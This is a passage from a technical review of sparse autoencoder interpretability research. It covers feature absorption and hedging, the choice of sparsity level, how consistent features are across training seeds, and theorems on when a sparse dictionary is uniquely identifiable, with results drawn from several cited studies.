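Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the child's latent could no longer reconstruct every case alone, because it adds the two directions in a fixed ratio. With both features at full strength, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's own latent supplied the rest by firing weakly, at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent's latent didn't fire at all. The pattern was weaker when the child occurred without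 its parent 5% of the time. A TopK-style SAE also showed absorption, since covering two features with one latent allows another latent to fire.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples and then prompted it to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects a property along a single direction of the activations, and then found the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction.

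For S, this was latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S words on which it fires).

Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

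Two *ablation* tests showed that this small component matters. In each, the researchers set a latent's value to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. But latent 1085 adds much more than a letter, so the effect could have come from another part of its direction. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect largely disappeared. So on "short", the model gets the first letter from the part of latent 1085 along the direction it shares with other S words.

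Comparing directions would have missed this, because latent 1085 doesn't count as a match for "starts with S" at a cosine cutoff of 0.7, or even 0.4.

### Telling splitting from absorption

A letter's latent may fail to fire on some words because another latent covers them. In one SAE at layer 0, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is ordinary splitting, and it is harmless because anyone who looks for the letter L can find both latents.

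Chanin and colleagues detect such splits with a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe limited to *k* latents. They train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the *k* latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. If allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01, so one latent was enough. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate the two cases well.

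The absorption metric uses the split latents found by the splitting test. It considers the words on which all of a letter's split latents fail to fire but the full linear probe is right. For each word, it uses a fast approximation to ablation to find the latent with the largest effect. The word counts as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter.

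The cosine condition is weak, since about one in nine random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations would pass it. The metric therefore relies mostly on the ablation. It counts absorption only when a single latent dominates and none of the letter's own latents fire, so it misses partial and shared absorption and probably underestimates the rate. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents on the original word has little effect.

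*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, extends the metric to partial absorption and to cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the newer version replaces the ablation with each latent's contribution along the probe's direction, so it can be used across layers. However, this version gives weaker evidence that the model uses what the latent adds.

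Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. We would expect both from the mechanism, since a wider dictionary has room for more latents tied to single words, and a tighter limit on active latents makes it more useful to save one. Changing the two settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

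### Zero, one or two

In the toy model, three ways of counting the parent feature give different results. Counting by encoders gives zero, because no latent fires exactly when the parent is present. Counting by decoders gives two, because two latents add the parent's direction. Counting by linear probes gives one, because a probe needs one direction to detect the parent in every case.

In Gemma 2 2B, if we count latents by what their encoders detect, we find one for "starts with S", ignoring the S-words on which it fails to fire. If we instead count every latent whose decoder contains the "starts with S" direction, we get latent 6510, latent 1085 and any others that have absorbed it, so the total grows with the number of absorbed words. The probe again finds one direction.

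The probe's answer looks right here, and the second ablation test supports it, because the direction that identifies the first letter of other words also matters for "short". But the researchers had to choose which properties to probe for, so the count of 26 letters was set in advance. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Counting all of a network's states this way would require a list of properties to probe for, which the SAE was meant to supply.

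Absorption also distorts the count of features active at one moment. When the parent and child features are both present in the toy model, only one SAE latent is active.

### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its dictionary contains several smaller ones, each made up of the first *m* latents for some *m*, and every one of them has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. The loss adds up their errors:

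$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. (Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each level.)

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent from the toy model. For the activation *p* + *c*, its squared error is 1 if the latent fires, because *c* is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Failing to fire on *p* + *c* therefore adds 0.05 to the average loss, which outweighs the saving from absorption unless the penalty is very strong.

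*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested the design on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested levels. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE used three latents per first letter on average and the Matryoshka SAE used one. Both SAEs had the same model, dictionary size and sparsity, so this threefold difference came from the training objective. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

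Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Feature Hedging* that the inner levels have another defect because they are narrow SAEs. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature also points partly towards the other. They call this *hedging*.

In the smallest dictionary, which has a single latent, the average squared error is 0.05 if the latent points exactly along *p*, because the SAE misses *c* in 5% of activations. If the latent tilts towards *c* until the child's component is about a quarter of the parent's, the error falls to about 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with one latent on features with these frequencies and found a tilt of about that size. If two features tend not to fire together, the latent picks up a *negative* component of the one it doesn't track. The three researchers contrast the two failures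 as follows.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Condition | one feature implies another | any correlation between features |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | different | roughly the same |
| Worse in | wide dictionaries | narrow dictionaries |

Researchers measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and comparing how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones with how far they moved along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 latents to 65,536, but it never reached zero. When the researchers added just one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new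 latent's direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the new latent's direction.

The latents in a small dictionary may blend one feature with pieces of its neighbours, rather than represent the same features as a large dictionary in less detail. Widening the dictionary to separate them encourages absorption. In these models, no dictionary size eliminates both errors.

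Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE an adjustable weight, and in a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. But a single weight can't cancel both errors for every family of features.

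*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) suggests that Matryoshka SAEs have a low absorption rate partly because of what researchers measure. The paper distinguishes "hard" absorption, in which a latent doesn't fire at all, from a soft form that researchers miss if they only check whether the latent is active. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the hard form but are still vulnerable to the soft one. The paper suggests that a full solution may require relying less on sparsity.

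Other designs change the objective or the architecture. *C²R* (2026) attributes missed firings to ordinary training, which evaluates sparsity one activation at a time. It adds a penalty for choosing latents inconsistently across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews SAEs that build parent and child features into the dictionary, including one that learns a forest of linked features. It also reports an argument that two features don't necessarily form a real hierarchy of meaning just because the parent fires whenever the child does.

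### The wrong number of active latents

The sparsity setting can change the count even when the dictionary has room for every feature. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out when a single latent for a family such as "fruit" gives a lower training loss than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. They also call this absorption, but they mean that the parent latent replaces its children, whereas in the toy model the child's latent survives and the parent's fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

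Suppose *k* children are present, and each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents cost λ*k* and reconstruct the activation exactly. The parent's latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²*k*. The single latent is at least as cheap once

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two children and α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.5. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.8 with two latents and 0.9 with one. At λ = 0.6, it is 1.2 with two and 1.1 with one. The penalty therefore determines whether the same activation gets two latents or one. The formula compares only these two extremes, but a trained dictionary can mix them.

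Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, which researchers often treat as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy, has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low corrupts the latents. They built a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 are present on average, and trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11 the SAE learned the features exactly. At 18 it learned many correctly, but some latents mixed several features, and at 5 every latent did.

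The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. When too few latents are active to cover the features present, a latent that includes pieces of correlated features gives a lower error on average than a pure one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, and training moved it away.

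This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to choose the one with the lower error at a given L0. A researcher using that method would reject the true features even if they had them.

Nobody knows the true L0 for real models, so they propose computing the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in similar directions, so mixing should raise this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Llama 3.2 1B it had a clear minimum. In Gemma 2 2B it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models the average rose as L0 fell below about 200, and small probes built on the latents performed best at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features.

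The test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one, as its authors acknowledge. It also treats similarity between directions as a sign of error. The features in the toy model are perpendicular, but related features in a language model may have similar directions. If they do, the dictionary with the lowest average cosine may not be the correct one.

On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest single latents for letters at a lower L0, between 25 and 50, in the first half of Gemma 2 2B. The two studies used different SAEs, and some of the probes behind the figure of 200 combined 16 latents, so the numbers don't directly conflict. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that at layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for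 others in the same dictionary.

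## Do two training runs find the same features?

The seed only sets an SAE's random starting weights, so it has no wrong value, unlike the dictionary size or L0, which a researcher could in principle get wrong. If SAEs recover the network's own features, two runs that differ only in their seed should return the same latents in a different order.

Leask and colleagues' equal-sized GPT-2 SAEs had an encouraging 94% match, but Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were *shared* between two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of a feedforward block, one of the components inside each layer. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching by encoder and by decoder gave it the same partner, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7.

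The similarities formed two clusters, so many latents had either a clear counterpart or nothing close to one. The 0.7 cutoff still matters, because a fair number of the partners that both pairings agreed on probably fell just short of it. The average similarity for those partners was 0.72.

In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose also found that in Pythia-160M the shared fraction fell when they enlarged the dictionary or raised *k* in a TopK SAE, and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch, partly because they expect absorption to get worse with longer training. Their explanation is that the loss has many local optima, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

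Many of the unmatched latents seem to be interpretable rather than noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description separated 100 texts on which the latent fires from 100 on which it doesn't. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that occurred in only one run also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the first latent and could not have told from that SAE that it was missing.

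### Pooling the runs

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE (about 11,500 of 32,768) had no match in any of the other eight. If each run finds only some of the features, pooling even nine runs may not complete the list.

A ninth run therefore adds about 11,500 entries to a list compiled from the first eight. If 42% is typical of any two runs, the second run adds about 19,000, and the third through eighth each add between 11,500 and 19,000. The pooled list would then have between 132,000 and 177,000 entries, four to five and a half times as many as any one dictionary.

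The list also keeps growing as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero. If that trend continued, every new run would add thousands of entries. Nine runs are weak evidence for such a forecast, and a growing list doesn't prove that the network has that many features. Several runs could divide the same material differently, and under the 0.7 cutoff each could appear to add new features. Unstable latents from different runs tend to occupy the same part of activation space, which is some evidence that this happens.

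### Reappearance across 96 runs

Two runs can't show whether a particular latent is reliable or was lucky once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, and changed only the starting weights. For each latent *i* in one SAE, they estimated the *reappearance probability*:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs that contain a match for latent } i}{95}$$

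A match here requires only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A latent is called *stable* if its probability of reappearing in another run is at least 0.95, which means it reappears in at least 91 of the other 95 runs. It is called *unstable* if that probability is at most 0.05, which means it reappears in four or fewer.

The average probability was about 0.75, which is also the average share of one run's latents that have a match in another run. Paulo and Belrose's corresponding figure was 42%, but the two studies used different models and took activations from different places. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and an easier test, since they didn't require the encoders to agree.

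The table gives the same measurement for other kinds of SAE at the same layer and dictionary size. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*. The last column converts the stable share into a number of latents.

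| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable | Stable latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 13,270 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% | 12,520 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 10,140 |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% | 9,180 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 8,550 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% | 8,180 |
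| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 8,570 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 11,730 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% | 10,220 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 10,160 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% | 9,860 |

At a similar L0, the ReLU SAE has about 4,700 more stable latents than the TopK SAE with *k* = 64 but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but the trade-off doesn't account for the whole difference. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains almost the same variance as the TopK SAE with *k* = 32, yet it has about 2,400 more stable latents. The JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 matches the TopK SAE with *k* = 80 in explained variance and has about 1,700 more. The architecture itself therefore changes how many latents recur, even though the activations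 are the same.

In the TopK SAE with *k* = 64, about 6,200 latents are neither stable nor unstable. Whether they count as reproducible depends on how many failures to reappear the definition allows.

More training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the main TopK design on 10 million to 10 billion tokens of text. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off near 8%, or about 1,300 latents. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

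Unstable latents also fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), and many respond to spelling. For example, one unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", while a stable one fires on the phrase "no longer". Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appears in the descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions, it sorted latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

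Since stable latents survive a change of seed, their number might seem a better estimate of the number of features than the size of the dictionary. But it grows with the dictionary. In a separate comparison of sizes at layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share was 44.7% with 16,384 latents, 44.0% with 32,768 and 43.2% with 65,536. The number of stable latents therefore rose from about 7,300 to 14,400 and then 28,300. (This comparison puts the stable share of the smallest dictionary below the 52.2% in the table, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.)

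Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, and this holds in most of these comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three layers in each of three models, and the stable share fell from the smallest dictionary to the largest in seven of the nine layers. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 51% to 32% in layer 7 but rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4.

### A conflicting ranking

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that SAEs can be highly consistent across seeds with the right design, and that researchers should report consistency routinely. Their measure pairs the decoder directions of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosines:

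$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of latents and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if the two dictionaries contain the same directions, and it uses no cutoff. (The initials stand for Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient.)

The SAEs had 16,384 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, with three seeds for each setting. For each design, only the settings that gave the highest consistency were kept. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

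| SAE type | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores seem to contradict the other two studies. They are much higher than the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose report. TopK also scores highest here and the standard SAE lowest, but Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite order, as did Paulo and Belrose when they compared architectures on GPT-2.

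The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose report almost certainly comes from TopK SAEs, the design that Song and colleagues recommend. Paulo and Belrose don't name the architecture beside the figure, but they contrast their own SAEs with earlier, more stable ones that used "ReLU instead of TopK", and they vary *k* as one of their settings. They also report that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more. Song and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken when they describe the overlap as "as low as 30% for Standard SAEs", and a switch from standard SAEs to TopK probably doesn't explain why the studies differ.

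Most of the gap in reported agreement comes from how it is measured. An average cosine similarity can be very different from the share of latents above a cutoff. If every latent had a partner at a cosine similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 but the share above 0.7 would be zero. For Paulo and Belrose's first two SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't. The pairings agreed for at least the 42% of latents that were shared, so the overall average must be between about 0.49 and 0.72. The same two SAEs can therefore be described as sharing 42% of their latents or as having a consistency of perhaps 0.6.

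Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had a cosine above 0.58 for two of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Together with the average of 0.82, this implies that between 54% and 83% of the latents would pass a decoder cutoff of 0.7. The 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for TopK on GPT-2 falls within that range, so the two studies may not disagree about TopK. Song and colleagues also selected for consistency, which on Pythia-160M led them to *k* = 20, the lowest value they tried. Both other studies found that a lower *k* raises agreement.

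The ranking is harder to explain, and the choice of cutoff can reverse it. This reversal appears in the results of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), although the paper doesn't mention it. The paper compares SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million, and counts shared latents as Paulo and Belrose did, but at three cutoffs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba.

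| Cutoff | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.7 | 29.5% | 18.2% |

The ReLU SAEs have more near-perfect matches, while the BatchTopK SAEs have more moderate ones. Moderate matches count towards an average but fall below a cutoff of 0.7, so BatchTopK could come out ahead in a study that uses the average and ReLU in one that uses the cutoff. On Pythia-160M, however, ReLU was ahead at all three cutoffs.

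The choice of measure also can't explain the whole reversal between Song and Gerasimov. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, 81% of the latents have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The average best cosine is therefore at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54, even if the remaining cosines were zero. Song and colleagues' standard SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.47. Scoring both SAEs the same way would still leave a gap, so the SAEs themselves must differ.

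The most likely reason is *dead latents*, which almost never fire. They receive little training and can stay close to their random starting directions, which are unrelated across seeds. Song and colleagues report that their standard and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents than their TopK and Gated ones, and that rarely used latents lowered the standard SAE's score. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains silent latents to reduce the remaining error. If dead latents are the cause, the low score for standard SAEs comes more from unused latents than from disagreement among those that fire regularly. Recomputing the score over only the regularly firing latents would test this.

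The settings may also have affected the scores. On Pythia-160M, the most consistent standard SAE used the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger penalty might have made it more consistent. JumpReLU's score rises from 0.49 to 0.74 between the two models, which is another reason not to treat the order of the designs as fixed.

### Consistency and correctness

Song and colleagues also tested whether agreement between runs indicates that the latents are correct. They generated activations from known features, so they could compare each SAE with the truth as well as with other SAEs. With 16 features in eight dimensions, and with the dictionary size and *k* both set correctly, TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. Standard SAEs reached 0.63, which is worse than it sounds. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions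 in eight dimensions would score about 0.6. (For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions the figure is only about 0.15, so chance doesn't explain the high scores on language models.)

Agreement between runs fell when the number of latents differed from the number of true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs scored 0.95 for matching the true features but only 0.77 for matching one another, because the spare latents could differ between runs. With 800 true features and 80 latents, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

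Further experiments by Song and colleagues show why it would be difficult to find the number of features in a language model by looking for the dictionary size at which agreement peaks. When some features are much more common than others, the SAE uses most of its latents for the common ones. The same dictionary can then be too large for common features and too small for rare ones, so no single size suits both. Their results on Pythia-160M fit this explanation. The rarest latents in a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

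High agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct. If the loss favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for blue and square, every run could learn the same compound, whatever the seed. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean an SAE finds the same incomplete set of features each time. Disagreement between seeds is therefore stronger evidence against a dictionary than agreement is for it.

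### Raising the agreement

The simplest way to raise agreement is to train on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for the same number of steps on different amounts of fresh data, then compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

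When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved only about 0.7 percentage points less of the model's predictive performance than those trained on 500 million. Two dictionaries can therefore perform almost equally well while sharing only 2% of their latents by this test. The individual directions were more similar than that figure suggests. Pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the latents, but most of those partners were too dissimilar to pass the test.

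These figures describe the effect of data and probably not of the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Starting from the same weights makes agreement more likely, especially for latents that hardly move during training, so runs with different seeds might agree less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on that shared seed.

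Another approach is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also eliminated about nine tenths of the latents. At *k* = 40, the ordinary SAE used 16,384 latents and the penalised one used 1,699. The share of latents that were shared between runs therefore rose from under 2% to 35%, but their number only about doubled, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Overlap without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of the ordinary SAE's latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with about 75% in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs.

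Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by making the dictionary smaller, and they propose comparing it with an ordinary SAE that has about as many latents as survive the penalty. They also cite a method that repeatedly retrains an SAE and keeps only the latents with the most influence on the model's predictions. That method ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. The penalty left 1,699, more than eight times as many, and the two procedures use different tests to decide which latents to keep. So although Jedryszek and Crook see the two results as converging on similar sizes, the comparison is weak evidence about the number of features in either model.

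Gerasimov and colleagues compared several other remedies. Giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. Choosing latents after training worked better. They took their deduplicated pool of latents from several SAEs, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained almost as much variance. However, they still chose the dictionary's size themselves, and they needed several ordinary SAEs to build it.

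The brief training also undid some of the selection. In the example shown, every chosen latent had a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more before this training, but some fell lower during it. The training objective therefore favours some directions that few other seeds find, even when training starts from a dictionary chosen to avoid them.

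## When is a sparse decomposition provably unique?

Two SAEs may learn different dictionaries because training didn't find the best one, or because several are equally good. Mathematicians in *dictionary learning* studied when the best dictionary is unique well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They call a problem *identifiable* if its solution is unique up to trivial changes, such as reordering the dictionary's entries.

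An activation can have more than one sparse decomposition even if we know the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (1, 1)/√2 for "blue square". The activation (2, 1) equals 2 times "blue" plus 1 times "square", but it also equals 1 times "blue" plus √2 times "blue square". Each list of coefficients, or *code*, has two nonzero values and reproduces the activation exactly.

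Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error and L0. The two codes tie on both, so these criteria don't determine whether the activation means "very blue, and square" or "a blue square, with some extra blue". An L1 penalty would favour the code with the compound, because its values add up to 2.41 instead of 3. A function that penalised rarely used entries more heavily could favour the other. A trained encoder returns only one code, but someone could train another encoder for the same decoder to return the other.

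The *spark condition* rules out such ties. Call a code *k-sparse* if at most *k* of its values are nonzero, and let *D* be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. The condition is that for all *k*-sparse codes *a* and *a′*,

$$D a = D a' \;\Longrightarrow\; a = a'$$

The three-entry dictionary does not guarantee unique codes at *k* = 2, because (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, √2) are different codes for the same activation. It does at *k* = 1, because no two of its directions lie on the same line. In general, two *k*-sparse codes can differ in up to 2*k* places, so uniqueness requires every set of 2*k* directions to be linearly independent. A large dictionary can meet this condition only if the activation space has at least 2*k* dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the condition can hold for *k* up to 384.

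Directions drawn at random in enough dimensions satisfy the condition with probability one, but trained directions aren't drawn at random. A dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and their exact sum fails the condition at *k* = 2 in any number of dimensions. Checking the condition for a large dictionary is also impractical because the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

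### From planes to directions

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough data determine any dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. They assume that a dictionary of *d* entries generated every data point exactly, with at most *k* entries active at a time, and that the data include enough varied points from every combination of *k* entries. Any dictionary of *d* entries that reconstructs all the data with *k*-sparse codes must then be the original, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

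The proof is easiest when *k* = 1. Every data point then lies on one of *d* lines, one for each true entry. A competing dictionary must have an entry on each line, and no entry can lie on two lines. Since it has only *d* entries, exactly one lies on each line.

For *k* = 2, suppose the dictionary has three entries in three dimensions. The three pairs of entries span three planes, and every data point lies on one of them. Suppose also that each plane contains four points in different directions. A competing dictionary has only three pairs of entries, so at least two of the four points must use the same pair. Those two points determine the plane, so the competing pair spans that plane too. Once all three planes match, their intersections give the entries. For example, the plane through entries 1 and 2 meets the plane through entries 1 and 3 along entry 1. For larger *k*, Hillar and Sommer repeat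 the intersection step until only lines remain.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If every reconstruction is within a distance ε of its data point, and ε is below a threshold, each recovered entry is within a constant times ε of a true one. The constant depends on the dictionary and the data. The threshold is needed because a dictionary with too few entries can fit the data if we tolerate enough error. For example, suppose the true entries are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each data point is one of them. Replacing two entries with half their sum gives a dictionary with one entry fewer, and leaves an error of about 0.71 on the points those two entries generated.

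Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the data don't have to include every combination. Suppose nine entries are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and each activation uses the three entries in one row or one column. Only 6 of the 84 possible combinations of three occur. But each entry is the only one shared by its row and column, so enough data from those six combinations determine all nine entries.

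### How much data is enough?

Song and colleagues base their case for consistent SAEs on Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which uses *k* times the square of C(*d*, *k*) data points, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *d*. The table compares this bound with two others, for a small synthetic dictionary and for one the size of a typical GPT-2 SAE.

| Guarantee | Data points | *d* = 16, *k* = 3 | *d* = 16,384, *k* = 64 |
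|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hillar and Sommer, specially constructed data | *k* C(*d*, *k*)² | 940,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, specially constructed data with noise | *d*(*k* − 1) C(*d*, *k*) + *d* | 17,936 | about 10¹⁸⁷ |
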